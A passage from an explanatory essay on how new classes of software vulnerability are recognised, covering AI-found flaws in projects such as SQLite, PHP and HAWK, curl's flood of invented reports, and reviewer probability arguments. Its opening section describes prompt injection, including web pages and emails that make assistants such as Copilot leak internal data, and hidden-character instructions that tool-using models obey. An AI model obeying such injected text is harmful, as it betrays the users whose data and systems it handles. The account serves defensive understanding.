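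In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a user's input could make a language model ignore its developer's instructions. That month the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, and he soon wrote that he did not know how to solve it. The security company Preamble later said it had privately reported the same problem to OpenAI in May 2022.

In most early examples, people misled an assistant they were using themselves, which often harmed nobody. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the misleading instructions could be in a web page the model read. A stranger could then misdirect somebody else's assistant, which is much easier to recognize as a security problem.

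People still argue about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability or a property of language models. Developers train models to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and there is no faulty line of code to correct when a model follows the wrong ones. But anyone who connects an assistant to their email expects that strangers can't give it orders, and breaking a rule is a vulnerability even when the rule is implicit.

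In practice, CVE numbers have gone to products that let injected text do harm. One of the first, in April 2023, was for LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, because it could run a model's output as code. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make its Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking anything. But in January 2026 Microsoft declined to treat several other Copilot issues as vulnerabilities, including prompt injections that revealed the assistant's hidden instructions. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether an outsider gains something the system was supposed to protect.

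The catalogues added prompt injection fairly quickly. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, put it first in its 2023 list for language-model applications and kept it there in the next edition. MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024, a little over two years after Willison named the problem. The title follows the pattern of the SQL injection entry, and this similarity suggests that a careful developer could make the input harmless.

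The UK's National Cyber Security Centre challenged that comparison in December 2025. SQL injection has a reliable fix, since a program can send the visitor's text separately from the command. A language model can't separate the two this way, because it receives everything as a single series of word fragments and predicts what comes next. This is scut's channelling problem, but with no special character to look for. The centre advised developers to assume that a model can always be misled and to limit what it can do when that happens. It warned that developers who expected a complete fix could cause a wave of break-ins like the one that followed SQL injection.

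The centre's argument is convincing for current models, and tests of defences support it. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some researchers have instead built systems that add the separation the model itself lacks, by keeping outside text away from the part that decides what to do. This can block many attacks, but it limits what the assistant can do.

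*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five models would follow instructions written in characters that people cannot see. Across 8,308 outputs, models that could use tools, such as running code, followed these instructions far more often than models that could not. This is a problem for developers because tools are also much of what makes an assistant useful. The models' weaknesses varied by company, so companies can probably reduce the problem even if they can't remove it.

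By 2026, prompt injection had working demonstrations, independent confirmation, catalogue entries and paid defences. Few doubted that it was real, but specialists still disagreed about whether model makers owed their users a fix or developers who built on the models had to contain the damage.

### How rare new classes are

How sceptical a reader should be depends partly on how often new classes appear. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) seems to answer this. It analysed severity ratings for 118,173 vulnerabilities published from 2005 to 2019 and found that "only a few vulnerability types" dominated and that little had changed.

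However, their "types" are combinations of ratings for such things as whether an attack works over a network, how difficult it is and what damage it does. They are not classes in the sense used here, because the ratings don't record the cause of a vulnerability. A buffer overflow and a format-string bug in the same server could receive identical ratings. The ten most common combinations stayed the same from 2016 to 2019, even though Meltdown and Spectre became public in the middle of that period.

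Gueye and Mell wrote that the underlying kinds of flaw "change dramatically from year to year". They meant the mix of flaws already in the CWE catalogue, so this doesn't show that new classes are common either. The study mainly shows that many different mistakes have similar consequences.

MITRE's annual ranking of weaknesses is more useful because it sorts them by cause. The top three in 2024 were cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser), out-of-bounds writes (a program writes outside the intended memory) and SQL injection. Specialists had known all three for more than 20 years, so a new report is very likely to describe a known class.

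This still doesn't show how often claims to have found a new class are right. The databases mostly contain accepted claims, so they too have a survivorship bias.

### What the two errors cost

Accepting a false claim usually does harm that people notice quickly. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value on the day of Bloomberg's first article, and the public has still not seen an altered board. badBIOS took up specialists' time for weeks, and Skyfall and Solace for a few days. Maintainers lose working hours to every false report they investigate, and AI has made such reports much easier to produce.

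The harm from rejecting a true class is harder to see, and the record gives no reliable figure for it. Format-string bugs went largely unrecognized as a security problem for eleven years after the C shell report. Nobody knows how many break-ins resulted, and hardly anyone had rejected the class outright. Percival's cache attack was rejected more explicitly, but it has no known victims.

The two errors also affect different people. A maintainer who accepts a false report loses an afternoon and may look foolish, but rejecting a true one mostly harms the software's users, and the maintainer may never find out. This gives even careful, honest maintainers a reason to reject too many reports.

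Schor avoided much of this problem by calling the Skyfall claim unsubstantiated. That gave people a reason not to act on it yet, and he could have changed his mind without embarrassment if someone had produced a working attack.

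## Vulnerabilities found by AI and the people who check them, 2024 to 2026

Someone who reported a strange flaw in the 1990s had usually spent days or weeks on it, which discouraged idle claims. AI has made both correct and false reports easy to produce. Since 2024, AI systems have found serious vulnerabilities in some of the most widely used software, and people using chatbots have sent maintainers a great many invented ones. Almost all the real findings with public details are new instances of old classes. Reviewers now receive far more reports than they can read, which leaves them less time for an unfamiliar one.

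### From one bug to thousands

In October 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a small database built into most phones and web browsers. Under some conditions SQLite wrote to memory just before the start of a buffer, whereas an ordinary buffer overflow writes past the end. Google called it the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then looked for the same bug with a fuzzer, which feeds a program random input as the Wisconsin group had done in 1989, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time.

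The researchers showed Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the developers had missed. This works well for finding more instances of a known class, but it is unlikely to reveal a new class, because the search starts from a problem that somebody has already recognised.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, ended in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems, which worked without human help, together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, as well as 18 that nobody had planted. To score, a system had to supply an input that triggered an automatic detector, such as a memory checker. This rule kept false reports out of the results, but a flaw that no existing detector could catch scored nothing.

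The number of vulnerabilities found by AI rose sharply in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. Anthropic had given the model debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and a person checked each result.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* described some of the model's first results. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash any machine running OpenBSD, the operating system whose developers had searched their own code for format-string bugs in the 1990s. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in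 a line that automated tests had run five million times, but evidently never with the values that made it fail.

The model could also show how an attacker might use a flaw. In the Linux kernel, it combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported in May that the model had built an attack on another program that would let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website and make a fake site look legitimate. A reviewer with a working attack doesn't have to argue about whether the flaw matters.

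### Old classes in new places

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it listed 95 public CVE records and gave each a bug class. Grouped by cause, they look like this:

| Kind of flaw | Public CVE records |
|---|---|
| Writing outside the intended memory | 45 |
| Using memory after the program has released it | 15 |
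| Faulty cryptography, or faulty checks of identity or permission | 14 |
| Treating outside text as a command, query or code | 6 |
| Reading outside the intended memory | 5 |
| Everything else | 10 |

About two thirds of the vulnerabilities are memory errors. One critical error, in the telephone software Asterisk, comes from a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The Internet worm exploited the same mistake in 1988. Three vulnerabilities are injections into database queries, including a critical SQL injection in the publishing system Ghost that attackers could exploit without an account. The "everything else" row also contains familiar problems, such as endless loops and file names that lead outside the permitted folder. Only one record is labeled "other", and according to its title it is a stack buffer overflow.

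The labels are weaker evidence than they look because they come from Anthropic's own list of classes, and a reviewer who has to pick from a list will tend to give an odd finding the nearest label. But the titles are specific enough to check the labels against, and they describe ordinary mistakes.

A wider but less detailed picture comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Its researchers wrote that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and also the types of vulnerability that people find, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported. Monthly disclosures from all sources rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The group then compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the breakdown:

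| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Rated low risk | 39% | 69% |

The two risk ratings add up to 97 per cent in both columns, so about 3 per cent of each group was more serious. A smaller share of the AI findings were trivial and a larger share were middling, but by these ratings they were no more likely to be in the most serious few per cent. High-risk disclosures from all sources rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, but still made up only 3 per cent of the total.

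Google's researchers thought the difference probably had a lot to do with where people aim the tools. Mascellino (2026) explained in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that research programmes set AI agents to work on critical infrastructure instead of scanning everything. The comparison is also rough, because CVE records have no standard way to credit an AI, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. More importantly for the question of new classes, these "types" are consequences and risk ratings, as in Gueye and Mell's study, so the figures could have shifted this way without any new cause.

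One AI finding was not the usual memory error. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had an attack, which it believed they had developed with AI, on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The attack got past the tool's second login check. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* described the cause as a logic flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust that was written into the program. Flaws of this kind have existed for as long as programs have had logins, but traditional testing tools could easily miss this one because it doesn't cause a crash.

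Specialists have used strong language about some AI findings, mostly to describe how much damage the flaws could do. The security company Wiz ranked two flaws in the programming language PHP among the most severe "arguably in software history", a ranking that does not address whether their cause was new.

None of these findings establishes a new class of vulnerability, but they don't prove that AI has never found one. By November, 135 of the 230 CVE records for Anthropic's findings were not yet public, and outside reviewers had yet to review more than 31,000 of its models' candidate vulnerabilities. The published findings are also a biased sample, because most come from searches that were good at detecting known kinds of mistake.

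### curl and the invented reports

Many maintainers mostly saw the worst uses of AI, even as the best systems were improving. curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices, and a small team handles its security reports. The project offered rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In May 2025 the team received a flood of bogus reports written with AI, and the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, threatened to ban anyone who sent one. The reports kept coming, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026).

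Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. He suspected that reporters were after the money, since so many reports claimed to describe critical flaws.

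curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time.

Stenberg still saw AI as useful for finding bugs. According to one account of the decision to end the bounties, collected in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. He objected to people who submitted a chatbot's output without checking it. A system that submitted unchecked output in the AI Cyber Challenge would have scored nothing, but a person who sent it to curl lost only a few minutes and might win $10,000.

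The curl project had moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg soon called a mistake. CoClaw reported that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In May Stenberg wrote about Glasswing, which had offered open-source projects access to Anthropic's latest model through the Linux Foundation. By then maintainers could use the same kind of tool as the people sending them reports.

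Ending the bounty removed a reason to invent flaws and did little harm to honest reporters who didn't need the money. The threat of ridicule is riskier because a beginner with a chatbot may not care about it, while it could deter a careful researcher who has an odd finding and a reputation to lose. In 2017, even Fogh's sceptical collaborators might have called his idea about the kernel a waste of time.

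### Finding faster than checking

By October 2026 the reports were much better, and the difficulty was now how many there were. Anthropic claimed in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that maintainers had gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality reports. On one academic test, the share of vulnerabilities that language models found rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic sells such models, but its account fits what Google's researchers and several maintainers were seeing.

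| | May 2026 | October 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 29,439 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | about 1,900 | 6,123 | 6,376 |
| Share reviewed | 8% | 21% | 17% |

The reviewers began to catch up with the models over the summer but lost some of that progress in the autumn. Between the last two sets of figures, the models produced 8,527 new candidates and the firms reviewed 253. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has sorted it, so the total of 37,966 candidates is not a count of real flaws.

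Six outside security firms review the findings. They try to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94 per cent). In May, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* had reported 1,726 confirmed out of 1,900 (91 per cent).

Those rates are remarkably high compared with those for the reports curl was receiving a year earlier, but "confirmed" is defined broadly here. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they are outside the project's threat model or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them, or 12 per cent.

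Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without going through the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unsorted findings. These may include false alarms, according to the dashboard, though Anthropic's disclosure policy states that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report. Anthropic also promises there not to send a project large numbers of findings without contacting it first. Even so, by May some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, as eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported.

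On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the models' reports straight to maintainers who sign up, without human review. Anthropic published the results of an early test on 97 findings rated as serious. Of these, 85 met its disclosure standard, 11 were real but duplicated other findings, and one was invalid. On that evidence, few unreviewed reports will be false, though the sample was small and covered only serious findings.

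Maintainers' opinions of the reports were more mixed than the test results. Some were pleased, while others complained that the scanner had misread their project's threat model. This mistake is harder to eliminate than a false crash report, because the threat model may depend on an unwritten assumption, such as that nobody will open a configuration file from a stranger. Without that assumption, the scanner can misjudge whether a behaviour matters even when it describes the behaviour correctly.

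Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88 per cent of the 1,868 findings that both had assessed. But the firms agreed with Claude on only 170 of the 302 findings it rated critical, and rated the rest lower. Anthropic says this is because the firms consider each project's own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding.

Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. Projects that enrol no longer wait for an outside firm, and their maintainers take over the work of deciding what counts as a vulnerability. Even Anthropic has had trouble tracking its own findings. Three of its totals fell in November, mainly because it found that many of the vulnerabilities it had reported were duplicates of one another.

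### The PHP flaws

A backlog matters more when time is short. On 21 October 2026, officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to install an urgent update for PHP or consider taking their websites down. PHP runs on nearly 70 per cent of websites, and two flaws in it let attackers take control of a server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that some owners switched off their sites until they could update them, and that Wikipedia did the same with certain services.

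Researchers at the security company Calif found the PHP flaws in August through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation later verified them. The companies tried to keep everything secret until the patches were ready, because current models can quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack. They nearly succeeded, but the plan failed at the end. The PHP group had less than three months, whereas Intel and its partners had kept Spectre and Meltdown secret for seven.

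On the day itself, almost no website operators could have checked the claim. They rightly acted on the word of the PHP developers and of several organisations that had each confirmed the flaws. That confirmation had to happen in August and September, while very few people knew about the flaws.

The flaws had been in PHP for decades, and Wiz's researchers said that exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". A reviewer pressed for time might once have given such a report low priority, reasonably assuming that hardly anyone would go to the trouble. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders had always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to give them time, and that the gap was closing. Attackers also moved quickly after another AI discovery, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was using it within four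 days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

These cases are frightening but not typical. Google's researchers saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. A maintainer who treated every report as urgently as the PHP one would have no time for other work. But the exceptions make it valuable to respond quickly, which favours reports that a reviewer can understand at a glance.

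### Why familiar reports go first

A report of a familiar kind of vulnerability is easy to check. If it describes a buffer overflow, the reviewer runs the supplied file and sees whether the memory checker reports an error. The reviewer already knows what an attacker could do with the flaw, how to fix it and roughly how severe it is. An unfamiliar kind of vulnerability may not trigger any error. The reviewer then has to work out what rule the program was supposed to follow before deciding whether the program broke it.

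Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar report takes an hour to check and is right nine times in ten, while an unfamiliar one takes eight hours and is right one time in ten. In a 40-hour week, a reviewer can confirm 36 familiar flaws, or check five unfamiliar reports and confirm half a flaw on average. The unfamiliar flaws would have to be 72 times as important to be worth the same effort. Few reviewers do this calculation, but those with many reports to check quickly learn to favor the familiar ones.

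A maintainer who receives 300 vulnerability reports in a morning will investigate one that describes a way to bypass the login. The maintainer will probably dismiss one that says only that some responses arrive unusually fast, even if the timing reveals what other users have requested.

Ranking findings by severity can also lead reviewers to overlook new classes of vulnerability. Anthropic sensibly prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, but nobody can rate a flaw well before knowing what it lets an attacker do. The C shell bug of 1989 would have scored close to zero because it seemed only to let users crash their own shells. Removing duplicates carries a similar risk, since someone clearing thousands of similar reports has good reason to merge any two that look alike. In 2000, Red Hat and Conectiva mistook a format-string bug for a buffer overflow, even though they had only one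 report to consider.

The calculation also leaves out the value of recognising a new class, which can reveal flaws in many programs, as Evans's evening of searching for format-string bugs did. Confirming one more overflow in a video player fixes only that player. A reviewer who counts only the flaws confirmed each week gives no credit for the flaws a new class could reveal later, mostly in other people's software.

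## Checking an AI finding that fits no known category

Reviewers can check familiar reports quickly partly because a bug oracle, an automatic test such as a memory checker, does part of the checking. People built the existing oracles after learning that certain events were dangerous, so a new kind of flaw tends not to have one. The reviewer then needs another way to tell whether the report is right.

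### What a crash detector misses

The simplest oracle detects only crashes, so it misses flaws that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. In the hotel example, it would detect if the porter collapsed but not if he gave a guest the wrong key.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, works through a case from a text-searching library for the programming language Rust. For one pattern and a four-letter text, the library should have returned all four letters, but it returned only one. Nothing crashed, so another programmer's fuzzer, which had no oracle for right answers, missed the bug. matklad wrote a fuzzer that did find it, after first finding a different bug in the same version. This is weak evidence for fuzzing, as matklad admitted, because matklad knew which bug to look for.

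*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Engineers can build a detector for the first kind and run it on millions of programs, but they can't build one in advance for the voting rule because that rule depends on what the program is for.

Tools that search source code have a similar limitation. VentureBeat described one of them, CodeQL, as working "within predefined queries", which check whether outside data can reach a dangerous function. Somebody has to decide which functions are dangerous. The taint checker of 2001 could find format-string bugs because by then people had learned to worry about `printf`, which hardly anyone would have listed as dangerous in 1998.

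One remedy is to write a program's own rules into its code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that does this with a language model. Whenever the model judges code safe, it must list the invariants behind that judgement, which are the rules the program should always obey. CODE-AUGUR inserts them as checks that stop the program if a rule fails, and a fuzzer then tries to make them fail. A crash detector can then catch mistakes that would otherwise be silent.

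In GPSD, a program that handles satellite positioning, the model inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of a list. The maintainers had fixed an overflow by changing one function. The new check showed that about ten other parts of the program could still cause the same overflow.

CODE-AUGUR found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, but most of its invariants were simple limits on numbers and sizes. A model that misunderstands a program will also write that misunderstanding into the checks, and later readers may mistake it for what the developers intended.

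### Twenty-one old bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) reports an experiment on logic bugs, which ordinary detectors rarely catch. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its invariants, often without crashing or damaging memory. The researchers chose 21 such bugs that people had found and fixed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in a library for reading images, and four in two compression programs.

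They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it stood before each fix and tried four methods:

- code review, in which the model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests its guesses
- informal proofs, in which it tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails
- fuzzing, with help from the model
- symbolic execution, in which a separate engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solves for values that would break a rule

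In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which invariant the code broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the number of bugs each method found:

| Method | Given only the code | Also told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

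The 13 in the third row overstates how well symbolic execution did. The model found those bugs by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

Giving the model the invariant nearly doubled its score for code review and more than doubled it for informal proofs. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was identifying which rule to check, since it could usually find the violation once it had the rule. Programmers similarly overlooked format-string bugs for years, but Evans found a batch of them in an evening once he knew what to search for.

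The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having the right concept from the effect of knowing where to look, though. A statement such as "the decoder never returns more rows than the header declares" (an invented example) gives the reader a rule and also points them to the decoder. Some of the improvement probably came from the narrower search.

It also can't show whether a model would recognise a new class, because people already understood every bug in the set. That understanding let the researchers state the invariants, and the scoring depended on it too. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input for which the old and repaired programs gave different results, and people don't have a repaired program until they understand the flaw.

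Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review without hints, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. But Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models remember some of the old bugs, so part of the apparent progress may be recall.

Memorization can't explain everything the models found. They also found 316 other bugs in the same old code, 127 of them apparently unknown to the developers. In a separate search of current software, Claude found a flaw in macOS that let any local user change who owned system files and so take control of the machine. Apple's new hardware protections for memory didn't stop the attack because it didn't corrupt memory. Claude also found more than 100 errors in the part of Linux that checks small user-written programs before the kernel runs them. One had been there since 2020.

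These are serious findings that a crash detector would probably have missed, but their causes are not new. Apple called the macOS flaw a race condition, which is a mistake in the order of events. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. The experiment is good evidence that models can find old kinds of mistake without an oracle.

Confirming AI findings still took people who knew the software. Claude wrote a short Rust program that read memory after releasing it, which the Rust compiler is supposed to prevent. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and asked developers who are Rust experts to check the program before he filed it. He also held back a batch of other candidates until someone could check them.

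### Easter on the wrong day

An earlier project measured how often a model is right when it proposes the rules itself. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages. It inferred properties that each function should always have, then tested them on automatically generated inputs. For instance, it inferred that a NumPy function for drawing random numbers from a certain distribution should never return a negative number. The function sometimes did, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

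The agent wrote 984 reports for about $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56 per cent valid, but only 32 per cent both valid and worth sending to a maintainer. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from about 42 to 70 per cent.

The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were ordinary bugs, mostly in documented functions, and people would presumably agree even less about an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Ranking the reports helped a good deal. Claude scored them all, and 18 of the 21 with top marks (86 per cent) were valid.

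Neither ranking nor testing can settle whether a behavior is intended, as one of the agent's mistakes shows. The agent reported a bug in a date library because it returned days other than Sunday for Easter in some years. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended because it was using the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that this was confusing. Maaz and colleagues concluded in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide the right property to test.

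For later reports, the team paid three experts to review each serious bug, at an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any that even one expert was unsure about. This protected maintainers from bad reports, but the same rule would reject most findings of a new kind, because experts are usually unsure about them at first. Fogh's idea about reading the kernel, for example, would have been dropped.

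A strange finding can matter for security even if ordinary users never run into it, because attackers look for rare inputs on purpose. Ordinary users of wu-ftpd had little reason to type formatting directives, and the server's flaw went unnoticed for about seven years. Keles (2026), after filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, wondered in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* whether flaws that billions of users had never run into were important. That doubt is reasonable for reliability, but it is not enough reason to dismiss a security finding.

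### What a proof covers

Formal proof seems to avoid the problem of judgement, because a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem. Claude proved that programs built from 123 widely used libraries would not crash when they received input through any of 239 entry points.

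Nobody will read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and nobody needs to, because a small, well-tested program called the Rocq kernel checked that each proof established its claim. A reviewer can therefore trust a proof without trusting Claude, but still has to read the claim.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified description of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, which run different compiled code.

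The researchers started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, so each proof checks for the same failures as a crash detector, but for every input in the permitted range rather than only those a fuzzer tries. This is a large improvement for known kinds of memory error. But the Rust search library that returned one letter instead of four could have passed such a proof, because returning the wrong text isn't a crash.

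A new class may also lie outside the model. Spectre did, because the models of its day generally left out instructions that the processor ran and then discarded. A 2017 proof that a program never revealed its key could have stayed correct within its model after Spectre became public, even though the program leaked its key on real hardware.

When a program has a proof, the proof can still help a reviewer judge a strange report about it. If the reported effect is real, either it breaks a rule the proof didn't cover or one of the assumptions in the proof's model of the machine doesn't hold. The reviewer can test those assumptions one at a time, which is much easier than starting from nothing.

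### HAWK

An AI finding can also win acceptance quickly. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

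According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of its announcement on NIST's mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to study it. A month is still quick for a result that ended their candidacy.

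A signature scheme comes with a published estimate of how much work it should take to break. The estimate for the smallest version of HAWK was 2<sup>64</sup> steps, and the attack needed about 2<sup>38</sup>, roughly 67 million times fewer. Because the estimate was explicit, nobody had to argue about whether the attack violated an unwritten expectation. The attack also ran from beginning to end on a computer, and Anthropic published code that demonstrated it.

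Cryptographers had also worked out in advance what such a discovery would mean. HAWK hides a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could reduce the attacker's problem to one of half the size or less, but they did not have such a symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), Anthropic's paper on the attack, showed how to find one and then used the earlier method to recover the key. The AI result supplied a piece that people already knew was missing, much as the researchers who classified transient-execution attacks had marked gaps in their table.

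HAWK's designers were also expecting attacks, because researchers enter such competitions so that others will try to break their schemes. NIST had pointed out in May that HAWK relied on "relatively novel security assumptions", according to the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). No customers were using HAWK, so withdrawing it didn't require a recall or a patch. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

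Anthropic announced a second result that day, and it was much harder to check. Mythos Preview had made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so the researchers had to check the reasoning. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two people then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

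Both results came from the same model, and neither of the researchers who worked with it was an expert in the relevant field. The HAWK result was received differently because it had a working attack and because people knew from theory what to look for. HAWK is therefore an encouraging but atypical case, and it doesn't show how people would receive an AI finding that answered no existing question.

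### Twenty real findings in a thousand

How much a demonstration helps depends on how many of the reports are correct. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 reports fit no known category and 20 of them describe real vulnerabilities. New classes are rare, so a low share is plausible.

One reviewer only reads the reports, and accepts 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Another requires a demonstration, and accepts 60 per cent of the real ones and 0.5 per cent of the false ones. For comparison, the first reviewer also reads 1,000 reports of familiar kinds, of which 900 are real.

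| Reports and test | Real ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of accepted reports that are real | Real ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncategorised, reading only | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Uncategorised, demonstration | 12 | about 5 | 71% | 8 |
| Familiar, reading only | 720 | 10 | 99% | 180 |

The first and third rows describe the same reviewer using the same judgement. A rule of probability explains the difference:

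odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of real reports accepted ÷ share of false reports accepted)

The uncategorised reports start with odds of 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Reading multiplies these starting odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which gives 8 to 49, or 14 per cent. The demonstration multiplies the same starting odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.005 = 120, which gives 120 to 49, or 71 per cent. Familiar reports start at 9 to 1, so reading alone brings them to 72 to 1.

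Success with familiar reports is a poor guide to how well someone will judge strange ones. A maintainer who has spent a year on familiar reports will have been right nearly every time, and may wrongly expect to do as well with strange ones. The same limit applies to the good results from OSS Scanner's early test.

The stricter test misses eight of the 20 real findings, twice as many as reading does. Some flaws appear only on a busy server or on hardware the reporter doesn't have. Others, like Fogh's, are real even though the first experiment fails. A reviewer who closes these reports as false loses them for good, so it is better to call them unproved, as Schor did with Skyfall.

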